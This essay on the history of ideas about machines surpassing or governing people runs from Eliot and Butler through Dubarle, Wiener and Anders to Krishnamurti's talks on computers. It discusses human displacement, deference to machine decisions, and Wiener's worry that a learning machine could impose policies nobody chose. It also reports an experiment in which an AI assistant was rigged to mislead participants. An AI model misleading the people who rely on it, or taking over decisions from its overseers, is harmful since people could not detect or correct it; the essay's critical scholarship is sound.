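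In his last long speech, the narrator describes how people would disappear. Each invention makes others possible and has effects its inventor did not foresee, so he asks why a machine should not eventually find its own materials and reproduce by splitting or budding. By then most people will have become feeble and sickly because nothing needs their effort. The few remaining inventors and thinkers will have worn out their nerves trying to follow what the machines are doing. Natural selection will then eliminate these last people, who will fade "like the flame of a candle in the sunlight".

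The narrator's argument is weakest here. Small points out that he moves too fast from machine processes nobody can foresee to what "must" follow from them. Natural selection can remove a species when a rival takes something it needs, but the narrator does not say what machines would take from people, such as land or fuel. He also lacks Butler's argument about the mill owners, which explains why people would keep improving machines even against their wishes. In his account, idleness ruins most people before the self-reproducing machines arrive, so human decline does not require a contest with machines.

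Trost could have made these objections, but he only grumbles "Absurd!" The narrator therefore does better in the exchange, mainly because he responds to what Trost says, while Trost mostly repeats himself. But the narrator talks as if he had proved his prediction, when he has only defended it as possible. Small judges both men more harshly, and thinks that neither reasons well or speaks with any authority.

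### The "idle parasite"

Butler's professor was willing to grant that a steam engine has a little consciousness. Danta (2021), in *Panpsychism and speculative evolutionary aesthetics*, connects the professor's treatise with panpsychism, the belief that all matter has some element of consciousness. Eliot's narrator imagines machines with no consciousness at all. He calls consciousness "an idle parasite on the grand sequence of things" and compares it to a fowl screeching upside down from the saddle of a fast horseman. He counts its absence as one of the machines' advantages over us. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher John Searle later treated a lack of feeling or understanding as a reason to deny that machines think.

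The narrator took this idea from a theory now called epiphenomenalism, which holds that consciousness accompanies processes in the body but causes nothing. The biologist T. H. Huxley had made the theory famous with a lecture in Belfast, *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874). Huxley had repeated experiments on frogs that had lost the front part of the brain. The frogs still hopped and swam, and they avoided a book in their way when they jumped. He thought they did this without consciousness, which suggested that consciousness doesn't cause an ordinary frog to jump either.

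Huxley also reported the case of a man with a brain injury who had spells of behaving like a sleepwalker. During one spell he began a letter on the top sheet of a pile of paper. Each time someone pulled away the sheet he was writing on, he continued on the one below, until he signed his name on a fifth sheet that was otherwise blank. He then read over the page and added corrections exactly where the missing words would have been. Huxley admitted that nobody could prove the man felt nothing, but he thought the evidence from the frogs made that a reasonable assumption.

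Huxley concluded that an animal's consciousness affects its body no more than a steam whistle affects the machinery of a locomotive. He extended this to people, whom he called "conscious automata". In his view, when someone decides to stand up, a state of the brain causes both the standing and the feeling of having decided, and the feeling has no effect on the movement. If Huxley was right, Newton would have written the same books, word for word, without ever having a conscious thought.

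Huxley quoted an earlier version of the theory by Charles Bonnet, an eighteenth-century naturalist from Geneva. Bonnet imagined an automaton that does everything a man does, then gave it a soul that watches its movements and "believes itself to be the author of them". Eliot's narrator says nearly the same thing, that human consciousness "imagined itself moving its mover".

His conclusion depends on Huxley's theory that consciousness does nothing, even in people. If that is true, a machine loses no ability by lacking it. But if noticing and deciding really affect what people do, the machine lacks something that people use, and he would have to show how it could manage without it. It might manage another way, just as a ship moves through water without fins, but his only evidence is a coin balance and some laboratory instruments.

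However, the theory does not support the narrator's further claim that machines would be *better* without consciousness. If consciousness causes nothing, it cannot slow anyone down. The narrator's phrase "idle parasite" comes close to contradicting itself, because a parasite takes something from its host. His best defence is that the brain may need extra parts to produce feelings, and a machine could do without them. Huxley did write that the nervous system has "special apparatus" for producing states of consciousness.

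This defence faces an objection from the American philosopher and psychologist William James. In his January 1879 article *Are We Automata?*, James argued against Huxley that consciousness has developed slowly among animals, as useful organs do, and so probably has a use. He thought that a brain complex enough to respond to almost anything would also be erratic, and that consciousness steadied it by choosing among the possibilities. The argument from evolution is not decisive, because animals can keep a useless feature that does not burden them. But it is stronger against the narrator than against Huxley, because if consciousness is a burden as well as useless, it is hard to see why natural selection has not removed it.

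The narrator could still say that consciousness is useful now but will become useless later. He hints at this when he calls it a "mere stumbling of our organisms on their way to unconscious perfection". *On the Supposed Uselessness of the Soul* (1895), an article in the philosophical journal *Mind*, similarly described consciousness as a product of imperfect adjustment, and said it would cease once living things fitted their surroundings completely. This would answer James only if the world stopped changing. A machine that kept meeting new situations would go on stumbling, and might need whatever consciousness does for us.

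In the chapter, "better" can mean more capable or better for someone. The machines outperform people, and they do it painlessly, which counts in their favour. Huxley wrote that he would be glad to learn that animals felt nothing, given how much pain there must be in nature. But the narrator ends with a planet full of "mute orations" and "mute rhapsodies", with no consciousness "even to enjoy the silence". The machines might do everything people do, and more exactly, but nobody would benefit, so the narrator can call this progress only if he judges the machines by their output alone.

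### The dilettante and the carp

During the quarrel Trost also attacks the narrator's right to an opinion. He blames the narrator's "incurable dilettanteism in science as in all other things", and says that anyone who had once understood a delicate machine would see how much work it opens up for human minds. The narrator agrees, with a meekness he says deserves praise, but argues that because he is closer than Trost to the human average, he may find it easier to imagine people being surpassed. The more energy a creature has, he says, the harder it must be for it to conceive of its own death. He asks Trost to think of him as "a sort of reflective and experienced carp".

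Something isn't likely just because the narrator can easily imagine it, nor is it impossible just because an expert like Trost can't. The narrator also jokes that fish probably have fewer false expectations about one another than we have about them. The joke makes a fair point against Trost, whose forecast depends on what ordinary people will do with their freedom as well as on what machines can do. An average man may be a better judge than Trost of how many Londoners want to spend their days on high speculation.

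Eliot had seen a specialist dismiss an amateur she knew well. Her partner, the writer George Henry Lewes, had taken up science without a scientific career, and Huxley had savaged his first scientific book in a review. Rilett (2016) argues in *George Henry Lewes, the Real Man of Science* that Eliot drew on Lewes's experience when she created a scholar in another chapter of *Theophrastus Such*. That experience may also have influenced Trost's taunt, although Huxley's review was by then about 25 years old.

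At the end, the narrator says that his conclusion follows logically from the premises. Trost demands to know whose premises they are, and hopes that nobody means his. "Heaven forbid!" says the narrator, who adds that they are floating in the air like germs and that "Nobody really holds them". Butler had backed away from his own machine argument in much the same way when he wrote to Darwin. If the narrator means that nobody had defended the premises, he is wrong, because James names Huxley and three other writers who had argued that people are conscious automata. The narrator probably means that nobody lives by them, since he compares holding them to walking on one's head for a show, and real belief to running from an explosion.

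### Did Eliot copy Butler?

Butler came to think that Eliot had taken the chapter from *Erewhon*. His friend Eliza Savage wrote to him in September 1879 that nobody at her club could get through *Theophrastus Such*, and that the only readable part was "a most barefaced crib" from his novel. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of ideas about self-reproducing machines, suggests that Savage may have planted the suspicion. Butler repeated the accusation in his notebooks and in a letter of June 1880.

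The same history argues that Eliot could have reached these ideas independently. She had read *Origin of Species* within days of its publication and knew Darwin personally. Lewes had published a long discussion of whether animals are machines and whether feeling has any effect in the body. Her title comes from *The Coming Race* (1871), a novel by her friend Edward Bulwer-Lytton about a superior people living underground. The critic Ian Duncan, whom Small cites, traces the chapter's science to an old theory, revived by the scientists Richard Owen and John Tyndall, that life is continuous with the formation of minerals. This would explain why the narrator compares his machines to minerals changing silently in the earth's crust.

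Still, it is hard to believe that Eliot had never heard of *Erewhon*. It first appeared anonymously, and many readers took it for Bulwer-Lytton's sequel to *The Coming Race*. When the public learned that Butler had written it, sales fell by 90 percent. Eliot's title may therefore be a joke about both books. She may well have borrowed the ideas of self-reproducing machines and human decline from *Erewhon*, but Butler's professor never argues that machines would be superior because they lacked consciousness.

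### Small's reading

Small thinks Eliot foresaw the debate about intelligent machines better than the machines themselves. She finds in Eliot's 1879 chapter three of the four common features that the historian Aaron Benanav identified in recent writing about automation: the claim that machines are already displacing workers, the belief that what machines can do now shows they will soon do nearly everything, and the view of this result as both a dream and a nightmare. Trost describes the dream and the narrator describes the nightmare, and Eliot lets both exaggerate. Small reads the chapter as a parody of such writing, so she rejects the critic James Buzard's suggestion that Eliot herself may have wanted self-important humanity out of the way.

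Small is convincing about the parody, since a man who asks his friend to treat him as a carp is unlikely to be speaking for Eliot. "Foresaw" is perhaps too strong. Butler had already argued both sides in the 1860s, and Small herself says that the debate was taking shape in the 1870s, so Eliot was partly describing what she could already read. Her chapter lacks only the fourth feature, a call for the state to pay everyone a basic income once the jobs have gone. Neither of her speakers offers a remedy. Trost sees no need for one, and the narrator only wishes for "an occasional famine of invention".

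## Warnings about leaving decisions to machines, 1940s to 1960s

Butler's professor and Eliot's narrator imagined machines growing until people no longer mattered. After the Second World War, some writers feared that people would willingly leave their decisions to machines because they believed machines judged better. In *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948, the French Dominican friar Dominique Dubarle reviewed Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics*, published about two months earlier, and described how this might happen.

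Dubarle had trained in mathematical logic, according to Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique*, but he was not an engineer. He had probably never seen a computer, since hardly any existed and France had none. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, traces his technical knowledge to Wiener's book and a few articles in a French science magazine. In his review, reprinted in full in Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021), Dubarle wrote that a machine could calculate the path of a shell in thirty seconds, less time than the shell took to land. A skilled person needed at least two days. He thought such machines probably mattered more than the atomic bomb.

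Dubarle also described machines that engineers had built or might soon build, including one to run a postal cheque office and one to play chess better than an average player. He wrote that these first efforts already showed machines outclassing the natural powers of the human brain. That was true of arithmetic, but most of his other examples were still plans. Triclot points out that Dubarle missed Turing's idea of a general-purpose computer. Dubarle pictured a separate device for each task, so in this respect he underestimated what was coming.

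### The governing machine

Dubarle's governing machine (*machine à gouverner*) would at first forecast how a situation would probably develop, by combining the information it collected, for example on production and markets, with the average psychology of the population. It would also take account of the "mesures" possible at a given moment. Wiener translated these as measurable quantities, but the French word can also mean political measures, and Triclot seems to read it that way. On that reading the machine would be much more useful to a government, which could compare what would happen with and without a tax rise. Dubarle then imagined an apparatus covering all of a state's political decisions, to make up for what he saw as the obvious inadequacy of politicians.

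He thought this was possible because politics resembles a game in the mathematician John von Neumann's sense, where several players each choose among possible moves and each player's result depends on everyone's choices. Anti-aircraft equipment could already estimate where a pilot who knew he was under fire would probably go next, so machines could forecast human behaviour. A chess machine would show that they could also pick a good move. Dubarle admitted that politics has many more players than chess, far more data, and rules that nobody has fully defined.

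The machine would make the state the shrewdest player in every field and the only one able to coordinate all the fields. The state could then make everyone else choose between almost immediate ruin and cooperating with its plan, and Dubarle stressed that it could do this without violence, by playing the game. For example, a manufacturer may want to make tractors when the plan calls for lorries. If the state can predict his costs and how his customers and rivals will respond, it can place its own orders so that he loses money on every tractor and switches to lorries without being threatened.

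But a state can do this only if it has orders to place. Even if it can predict what a manufacturer will do, it still needs money or legal powers to ruin him. Even in a game, the cleverest player cannot always control the result. Suppose two players each show heads or tails for equal stakes, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. A player who decides by tossing the coin will break even on average against any opponent, however much the opponent calculates. Dubarle's conclusion therefore applies best to a state that is already powerful and governs people it can predict.

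Dubarle saw prediction as the main obstacle. The rules of human affairs change, partly because people react to each result. For instance, if a government forecasts a petrol shortage, drivers will fill their tanks and the petrol will run out sooner. His own example was the Gallup poll, which had just failed to predict Harry Truman's victory in the American presidential election. That example is not very good, because the pollsters had made the ordinary mistake of stopping their interviews too early to catch late changes of mind.

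Dubarle could find only two conditions that would make prediction stable. One was that most people stayed ignorant, so that skilled players could exploit them and perhaps keep them ignorant. The other was that people had enough goodwill to leave their decisions to one or a few leaders. This second condition would also make the machine seem wiser than it was, since people who do whatever it recommends are easy to predict. He feared a world state in which the masses' "statistical happiness" depended on deliberate injustice, and called it "a world worse than hell for every clear mind". As a mild remedy, he suggested that the teams creating cybernetics take on a few serious anthropologists and perhaps a philosopher.

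### Wiener's reply

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, first published in 1950, Wiener quoted the review at length and called it very penetrating, but he disagreed about the danger. He thought the governing machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself, since it had less than a thousandth of a person's independent, purposeful behaviour. He worried instead that one person or group would use such machines to gain more control over everybody else, or that political leaders might govern without the machines but by methods as narrow and indifferent to people as if a machine had designed them.

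Wiener believed that both sides in the Cold War were already doing this. Each had what he called a "mechanistic technique" for making policy, though not a single machine that made it. He connected this technique with von Neumann's theory of games. He also took seriously a suggestion by Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, that a chess-playing machine might be a first step towards one that evaluated military situations and chose the best move.

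Wiener's reassurance about the machines themselves was provisional. He wrote that their great weakness, which "saves us so far", was that they could not yet take account of how varied human life is. A few pages later he made it harder to separate the danger of the machine from the danger of its user. He compared a machine that cannot learn, and so carries out instructions literally, to the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's story, in which a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death. A machine that can learn, he wrote, would not necessarily make the decisions its owners would have made. A ruler who used one to control other people might therefore impose policies that neither he nor anyone else had chosen.

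Wiener concluded that people remain responsible for what they delegate. He wrote that anyone who throws his responsibility onto a machine will find it coming back "seated on the whirlwind". He said the same of bureaus, armies and corporations, which he described as machines of flesh and blood. In 1980, the French official Lucien Kalfon took up Dubarle's phrase in a *Le Monde* column that Pièces et main d'œuvre also reprint. Kalfon pointed out that people always write the questions a computer answers, and argued that someone who hides behind the machine is giving up his freedom.

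Dubarle had become less alarmed long before then. In September 1950 he wrote in the review *Esprit* that the means for scientific government had hardly begun to exist, and that there was time to think about it. According to Triclot, the review's new editor, Albert Béguin, took over the political attack. Béguin was the literary executor of the Catholic novelist Georges Bernanos, and his editorial echoed Bernanos's 1947 book *La France contre les robots* ("France against the robots"). Bernanos hated the civilisation of machines, but he did not expect machines to outthink anyone. The robots he feared were the growing number of people brought up to want only what machines can give.

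The philosopher Bertrand Russell titled a 1951 article "Are Human Beings Necessary?" The title is about human redundancy, not about whether machines think better than people.

### Anders and the shame of being born

Neither Dubarle nor Wiener said much about why people would want to defer to a machine. The German philosopher Günther Anders, who had studied under Edmund Husserl and Martin Heidegger, thought they would do it out of shame. Anders fled Germany in 1933 and, according to Against the Current (2026), settled in Vienna in 1950 after 14 years in the United States. His best-known book, whose German title means roughly "the obsolescence of man", appeared in 1956.

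Anders got the idea of "Promethean shame" at an exhibition of technology in California in March 1942. In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen*, he says that he soon stopped looking at the exhibits and watched his companion, whom he calls T. Whenever one of the complicated machines started up, T. lowered his eyes and fell silent. He also hid his hands behind his back, as if they were too clumsy to be seen near the machines. Anders used the term, which refers to the Titan who stole fire for humanity in Greek myth, for the shame people feel before the humiliatingly high quality of the things they have made. He thought that T. was ashamed, above all, of having been born rather than designed and manufactured like the machines.

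Anders rejects the objection that people should be proud of machines because people made them. He answers that 99 per cent of people had no part in making them, and that factory workers each do too small a share to recognise themselves in the product. He says that a person seeing a computing machine for the first time murmurs at what it can do, rather than exclaiming at how clever "we" are. In the translation quoted in Desperado Philosophy's *Promethean Shame* (2026), what the machine can do "half gives him the creeps and half puts him to shame". The same page cites the American writer Nicholas Carr, who finds this one of the more perceptive descriptions of meeting generative AI, although Anders was writing about machines that mostly did arithmetic. In *Die Aktualität der Antiquiertheit* (2006), the historian Morat thought that Anders's book now looked antiquated in many respects.

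Anders argues that shame before machines leads people to defer to them. Someone meets a machine that outperforms him, as Anders thought computing machines undeniably did at some kinds of thinking, and begins to judge himself by standards that suit machines, such as speed and precision. Anders calls this deserting to the machines' camp. For example, an American air force instructor told his cadets that a human being was a "faulty construction" for the tasks ahead. The remark makes sense only if a person is a kind of construction. Once people see themselves as the unreliable part, it seems sensible to let the machine make the final decision. The decision then leaves out any question that nobody can put to the machine in numbers.

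Anders found another sign of this attitude in May 1956, when an American hydrogen bomb missed its target by six kilometres because the pilot did not operate a lever. According to Reuters, General Thomas Power said such things happen when one is dealing with human beings. Anders took this to imply that people do not belong near such perfect equipment. Power may only have meant that people make mistakes, but Anders rejects that reading without much argument.

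People can be ashamed of things that are not faults, such as an accent, so T.'s shame does not prove that he was inferior to machines. Anders thinks T. was wrong to rank himself below them and describes the whole attitude as self-degradation. He grants only that computing machines calculate better than people. He attributes the further conclusion, that machines also have better judgement, to the people who defer to them.

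It is less clear that shame makes people defer. Most people use a calculator because it is quick, and an official may follow a computer's recommendation so that he can blame the computer if the decision turns out badly. Anders also made his theory hard to test. When a critic said he had never observed Promethean shame, Anders replied that ashamed people hide their shame and may even feign indifference or impudence. By that reasoning, T.'s silence would be evidence of shame, but so would boasting.

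### The story of the computer and the Korean War

Anders wanted at least one identifiable historical example of this humiliation, and he chose General Douglas MacArthur. In his account, MacArthur proposed measures early in the Korean War that might have started a third world war. The authorities took the decision away from him and gave it to an "Electric Brain". They fed it only numerical economic data about the United States and the enemy, so deaths and ruined countries counted simply as profits or losses. Nobody asked it whether the war would be just. After a few seconds it reported that the war would be a losing business, and MacArthur's military career was over.

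Anders objected even though the machine's answer was humane. He called the episode the most momentous defeat that humanity had ever inflicted on itself, because people had put the question to a thing and waited for its reply. But a president who consults a computer and remains free to reject its estimate has not given up the decision. Anders's criticism therefore depends on whether anyone could have overruled the machine, and he asserts without argument that no one could.

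Anders adds that MacArthur took revenge by heading an office-machine company, where he could give the machines orders. In 1952 MacArthur did become chairman of Remington Rand, which made typewriters and the UNIVAC computer. Anders admits that the motive may be "philosophy fiction", but he does not say this of the Electric Brain. He calls it an open secret known around the world but gives no source.

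Ten years later, Krishnamurti told a shorter version of this story in a talk in New Delhi on 25 December 1966, part of which appears in the posthumous booklet *Prophetic Vision of the Sage Who Saw the Challenge of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He said he had been told that during the Korean War computers, not generals, had decided whether to attack China. In his account, the computers had information on the strength of both sides and answered, "Don't do it." His version leaves out MacArthur and the economic data, and it draws a different moral. Krishnamurti, whose main concern was how mechanical human thought already is, remarked that computers can't be corrupted as politicians and philosophers can. He then told his listeners that whether they could govern themselves mattered more than whether machines governed the world.

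The historical record supports only the background to the story. MacArthur did want to widen the war. Forces News quotes the historian Niall Ferguson's summary of MacArthur's case, which included attacks on Chinese airfields in Manchuria, and reports that President Truman feared losing control of the situation. Truman dismissed MacArthur in April 1951. The following month General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Senate that MacArthur's strategy would mean "the wrong war, at the wrong place, at the wrong time". *Nuclear Weapons and the Korean War* also describes the president, defence officials and senior officers as deciding how the United States would use its nuclear weapons. These accounts explain the outcome without a computer, and neither Anders nor Krishnamurti names a machine or anyone who operated it.

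The story is therefore probably false, at least in the form they told it. The US Air Force was using an early computer in Washington during the war to work on supply plans, and rumour may have turned this into a verdict on China, though that is a guess. Matray (2002), in *Revisiting Korea*, argues that historians' long neglect of the war allowed myths about it to develop. Political Theology's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* still repeats the story, on Anders's authority, as an early case of leaving the decisions of war to a machine.

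Americans told a similar story about Vietnam. Nextgov's *The Computer That Predicted the U.S. Would Win the Vietnam War* (2017) describes a television documentary in which the military historian James Willbanks calls it "the old apocryphal story". In the story, Pentagon officials in 1967 put everything they could count, from ships to machine guns, onto punched cards and asked the computers when they would win. The answer was that they had won in 1965. The computer's answer is ridiculously wrong here, unlike the wise one in the Korean story, but both stories assume that leaders would put such a question to a machine.

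The spread of the Korean story shows that by the 1950s and 1960s some intelligent people found it believable that a government would leave a decision to a machine, but it isn't evidence that any government did. Without the story, Anders has no historical case of leaders surrendering a decision out of shame, and his argument has to rest on people such as T. and the air force instructor.

### When people follow AI advice

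Psychologists can now test deference directly by giving people an adviser that is sometimes wrong. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave did this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), in three experiments with 1,372 participants. They used puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people want to say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult an AI assistant, and hidden instructions determined whether it answered correctly or incorrectly.

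People chose to consult the assistant on more than half of the puzzles. In the first experiment, they were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without an assistant when its answers were right, and 15 points less accurate when its answers were wrong. Using it also made people more confident, even when it had misled them. In the third experiment, the researchers paid participants for correct answers and told them how they were doing, but a faulty assistant still lowered their scores. People who trusted AI more tended to follow the assistant more, as did people who enjoyed hard thinking less.

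Following the assistant was not necessarily foolish. If the two effects stayed the same whatever the mix of right and wrong answers, having it would raise a person's average score as long as it was right more than 37.5 per cent of the time (25 × 0.375 = 15 × 0.625). Many AI systems do far better than that on such puzzles. But the participants could have checked each answer with a little arithmetic, and evidently they often did not. Nobody can check in that way whether a country should go to war, so a leader is much less likely to notice bad advice.

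The length and wording of an answer also affect how much people trust it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked participants to judge how likely a model's answers were to be correct. Longer explanations made participants more confident, even though the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's actual certainty, participants became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

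## Jiddu Krishnamurti: human thought is already mechanical

Jiddu Krishnamurti (1895–1986) thought the comparison between human minds and machines was mostly accurate, whereas Günther Anders thought people degraded themselves by making it. Krishnamurti believed that human thinking works from stored memory, as a computer does, and that people were living mechanically long before anyone built a computer. He expected machines to outthink people, but he was more interested in what people would learn from this about their own minds.

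The Theosophical Society was a religious movement that mixed Western occultism with Hindu and Buddhist ideas. Its leaders picked out Krishnamurti in Madras in 1909, when he was about fourteen, and brought him up to be the next world teacher. In 1929 he dissolved the order they had founded around him, and he spent the rest of his life giving talks in which he told people to accept no spiritual authority, including his own. According to Ravindra's *Meeting Krishnamurti*, Krishnamurti returned to the Society's compound in 1980, after nearly fifty years. He was 85, and computers were becoming one of his main subjects.

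### From electronic brains to artificial intelligence

On 14 December 1958, Krishnamurti told an audience in Bombay that a suitable electronic machine could apparently do whatever a human being could, and would probably write poems and translate books. He added that chemists were making drugs that gave peace of mind, and that a shallow person who had both the machine and the drugs would no longer worry but would be as shallow as before. The machine was only an illustration in a talk about why thought cannot solve people's problems.

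He kept returning to the comparison in the 1960s. In extracts collected by the Krishnamurti Foundation, he told listeners in Benares in 1963 that people who live by logic and stored memory are becoming "rather poor imitations of the extraordinary machines called computers", but added that he was not asking anyone to be illogical. He came closest to a political warning in Amsterdam in May 1968, when he said that a society was coming in which the machine would rule, and perhaps only the specialists would be masters, with everyone else as their slaves. He did not mention these masters in the later talks that his Indian foundation reprinted.

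From about 1980 his chief partner in these discussions was Asit Chandmal, a friend he often stayed with in Bombay. The Krishnamurti Foundation's notes to the recorded conversation *Krishnamurti with Asit Chandmal* describe him as an engineer by training who taught mathematical economics in London, became finance director of Tata Motors and then worked with start-ups in Silicon Valley. The two men argued about computers wherever they met, sometimes in front of a crowd. In *The Memoirs of Mary Zimbalist*, Zimbalist, who travelled with Krishnamurti, reads out her diary entries on two of these debates, held in Madras on 30 December 1980 and New Year's Day 1981. The second frustrated her because so much of it was spent explaining the first to newcomers, one of them a computer expert.

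Krishnamurti never claimed to understand computers himself, but passed on what specialists told him, and he seems to have misheard some of it. In 1981 he said that scientists were thinking about an "ultimate intelligent machine", which sounds like I. J. Good's "ultraintelligent machine". In 1985 he said that computers could now think backwards and forwards, and that the experts called this "architecture". His example was a man who must leave in the morning and so has to get up at five. The three professors he had met were probably describing how an expert system reasons, either forwards from facts to conclusions or backwards from a goal to the conditions it requires. So he had heard about real methods, but his talks are poor evidence of what the machines of the 1980s could do.

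Krishnamurti spoke about artificial intelligence repeatedly in his last months. At Rajghat, in Benares, in November 1985, he said that it would contain all the Gitas, all the Bibles and the Koran, and would tell people what to eat and when to go to bed. In his last public talk, on 4 January 1986, the month before he died, he said that once genetic engineering was combined with the computer, scientists might remove people's fear, their sorrow and their gods.

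### The argument step by step

Krishnamurti disliked systems and did not set out his argument as one, but most of the talks from 1980 onwards contain these steps:

1. Experience becomes knowledge, which the brain stores as memory. Thought is the response of that memory. It leads to action, which brings new experience, and the cycle starts again.
2. A machine that learns goes round the same cycle.
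3. So a machine will be able to do whatever thought does, only faster and better.
4. People have reduced themselves to thought.
5. So they have to ask what a human being is.

Krishnamurti usually explained the second step with chess. In a talk in Sri Lanka in November 1980, he described a computer that loses its first two or three games to a master, learns each time which move defeated it, and wins after three or four games. He told his audience that their minds work the same way. His examples were an engineer who thinks about bridges and railways for the rest of his life and a scholar of religion who can argue endlessly from the books he has read. Both, he said, only move "from the known to the known".

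Krishnamurti used "thought" to mean much more than reasoning. When someone born in India says "I am an Indian", or a man dislikes a person who once hurt him and likes another who flattered him, Krishnamurti saw a response of memory, as automatic as a program's output. He also counted fear, anxiety and the sense of being a separate self as products of thought. He relied on this broad meaning to reach the fourth step, which would be much less plausible if thought meant only calculation.

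Chandmal helped strengthen the fifth step. In December 1980 he described a small computer that spoke French when its owner put in one magnetic strip and Arabic when he put in another, and asked what would happen to teachers if engineers could connect such a strip to the brain. In *Is the Computer, or Is It Knowledge That's Destroying Us?*, Krishnamurti takes the idea further by asking what his brain would be for if he could wake up one morning as a linguist. People tend to answer such questions by naming something they are good at, and he could reply to nearly every answer that a machine might do it too. In Bombay in 1981 he asked the audience to stop laughing when he suggested that the computer would become a guru and hand out new mantras.

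A reader can take the question seriously without accepting every step of the argument. Even if a machine only imitates thinking and understands nothing, a translator it replaces still has to decide what to do with an ability she spent twenty years developing.

### Is all thinking the response of memory?

Nobody can think without having learned something, but whether the first step holds depends on what "the response of memory" means. To multiply 37 by 24, a person needs to remember the times tables and a method, but most people have to work out the answer, 888. If the phrase means only recall, a good deal of thinking is something else. If it also includes working things out, perhaps all thinking fits the description, but then a person can reach things they did not know before by thinking.

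One of Krishnamurti's favourite stories makes this difficulty worse. He was impressed that a computer had found two theorems that its programmers, well-known mathematicians, had never thought of. If a machine can get from stored knowledge to a new theorem, presumably thought can too. He might have replied that the axioms already contained the theorems, but by that standard anyone who has learned the rules of chess already knows every game that will ever be played.

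The American-born physicist David Bohm, who held many dialogues with Krishnamurti, did not accept that all thought is mechanical. Their conversation with Chandmal, which the Krishnamurti Foundation's *Is the Brain Different from a Computer?* reproduces without a date, contains the most sustained resistance Krishnamurti met on this subject. Bohm appealed to a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. If a set of axioms is consistent, rich enough for arithmetic, and listable by a machine, then some statements about numbers can be neither proved nor disproved from it. A mathematician can add one of these statements as a new axiom, but others will remain undecided. Bohm concluded that a computer with fixed assumptions will sooner or later meet a situation they do not fit, whereas a person can notice this and change them.

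Chandmal replied that Gödel's theorem limits brains as much as computers. He said that he goes to a doctor when his knowledge of medicine runs out, and that one computer could consult another in the same way. He seems to be right that the theorem does not settle the matter. It does not show that people change their assumptions without following some rule, and a programmer can write instructions for revising failed assumptions.

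Bohm's better argument does not depend on Gödel. He thought that thinking becomes mechanical when people treat their assumptions as absolutely fixed, which they do only out of habit, and so thought could be repaired. Krishnamurti disagreed. He said that even thought used rightly "is still not the other", by which he meant insight. His only reason was his definition of thought as the response of memory, so anyone who finds that definition too narrow can agree with Bohm.

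### Does a shared cycle make the brain a computer?

Most chess programs of 1980 did not learn the way Krishnamurti described. They looked ahead through huge numbers of positions and scored them by rules that programmers had written, and after a defeat they kept the same rules until somebody changed them. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s, which adjusted its own scoring, was much closer to his description.

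Even if a machine does go through the whole cycle, Krishnamurti's third step doesn't follow from the second. A rat in a maze also has an experience, remembers something, acts on what it remembers and learns from the result, but nobody expects it to learn algebra. What a learner can achieve depends on what it can store and how it can use what it stores, and the cycle specifies neither. The third step may still be true, but it needs evidence about what particular machines can do.

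Krishnamurti also shifts the meaning of "mechanical". In *Intelligence, Computers and the Mechanical Mind*, a seminar printed in his book *The Way of Intelligence*, he explains that he means repetitive. He soon says that thought, and the whole psyche, is a material process, as if that meant much the same thing. The tide is both repetitive and material, but it isn't thinking. A conversation between two friends is presumably a material process in their brains, but it may never repeat itself.

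A participant in the seminar objected that no computer has feelings. Another, named Sriram, answered with a story about a psychiatrist's program. People sat in a booth and told it their troubles, such as a wife who did not understand them, and came out convinced that the program understood them better than anyone else did. This sounds like ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s and which mostly turned people's statements back into questions. The story shows how readily people believe that a machine understands them, but it is not evidence that understanding is mechanical, because ELIZA had hardly any understanding.

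Chandmal brought up a stricter test, Turing's 1950 proposal that people should accept that a computer thinks if they cannot tell it from a person by exchanging typed messages with it. Krishnamurti drew a different conclusion from the same kind of match, telling an audience in Madras in 1980 that if the computer can do what the human brain can do, "then we are not ...". A perfect match would be consistent with either conclusion, so he needed an account of intelligence that didn't depend on comparing people with computers.

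### Entertainment or inquiry

Krishnamurti expected computers and robots to take over most people's work. He said people could spend the time this freed on entertainment, or they could turn inwards. He counted football and cinema as entertainment, but also temple worship, the Mass, and philosophy. In November 1985 he told his listeners at Rajghat that coming to hear him was probably entertainment too. He thought a brain occupied only with entertainment would wither like an arm kept still, but he gave no evidence for the comparison.

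The inquiry Krishnamurti recommended used no meditation technique, because he regarded any technique as one more thing to remember and repeat. In the seminar, he reminds the participants that they understand things through the intellect, hearing, sight and touch, which he calls material processes. He then asks whether there is any perception that is not a material process. He won't let them repeat themselves or say that they cannot answer. When someone says that they are stuck, he tells them to remain stuck, because another perception begins when people are really stuck. When one participant reports that the movement in the mind stopped for a moment and then began again, he replies that the participant is not stuck.

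In Bombay in February 1985 he also applied this idea to daily life, suggesting that people keep the knowledge they need for practical matters and wipe out everything else when they go to bed, as if they died at the end of each day. Oddly, he took the model from the computer, which can put its memory onto a disc and stay empty until someone gives it new instructions. If a computer can also empty itself, the human advantage has to lie in what the mind does after it is emptied.

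Much of what people do with their free time is neither entertainment nor inquiry. A retired man who looks after his grandchildren is not entertained for long, and he is not exploring his own mind. Krishnamurti might have replied that he does it for pleasure. In December 1980 he argued that people have always pursued pleasure. Chandmal said that they had also wanted an end to sorrow, and Krishnamurti answered that this was pleasure too. Achyut Patwardhan, who had been a leader of the Indian independence movement, then asked whether the search for inner freedom was also a pursuit of pleasure. It was a good question, because if every aim counts as pleasure, so does the wish to stop living mechanically. Near the end of the discussion, Krishnamurti asked whether their own inquiry was a pursuit of pleasure, and nobody settled the question.

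Patwardhan also objected that technology could never fill the inner emptiness everyone has. Krishnamurti told him, "Take a pill and you will never feel the void." But a pill could stop someone from feeling the void without filling it. Krishnamurti had made a similar point himself in 1958, when he said that a shallow mind on tranquillisers is at peace and still shallow.

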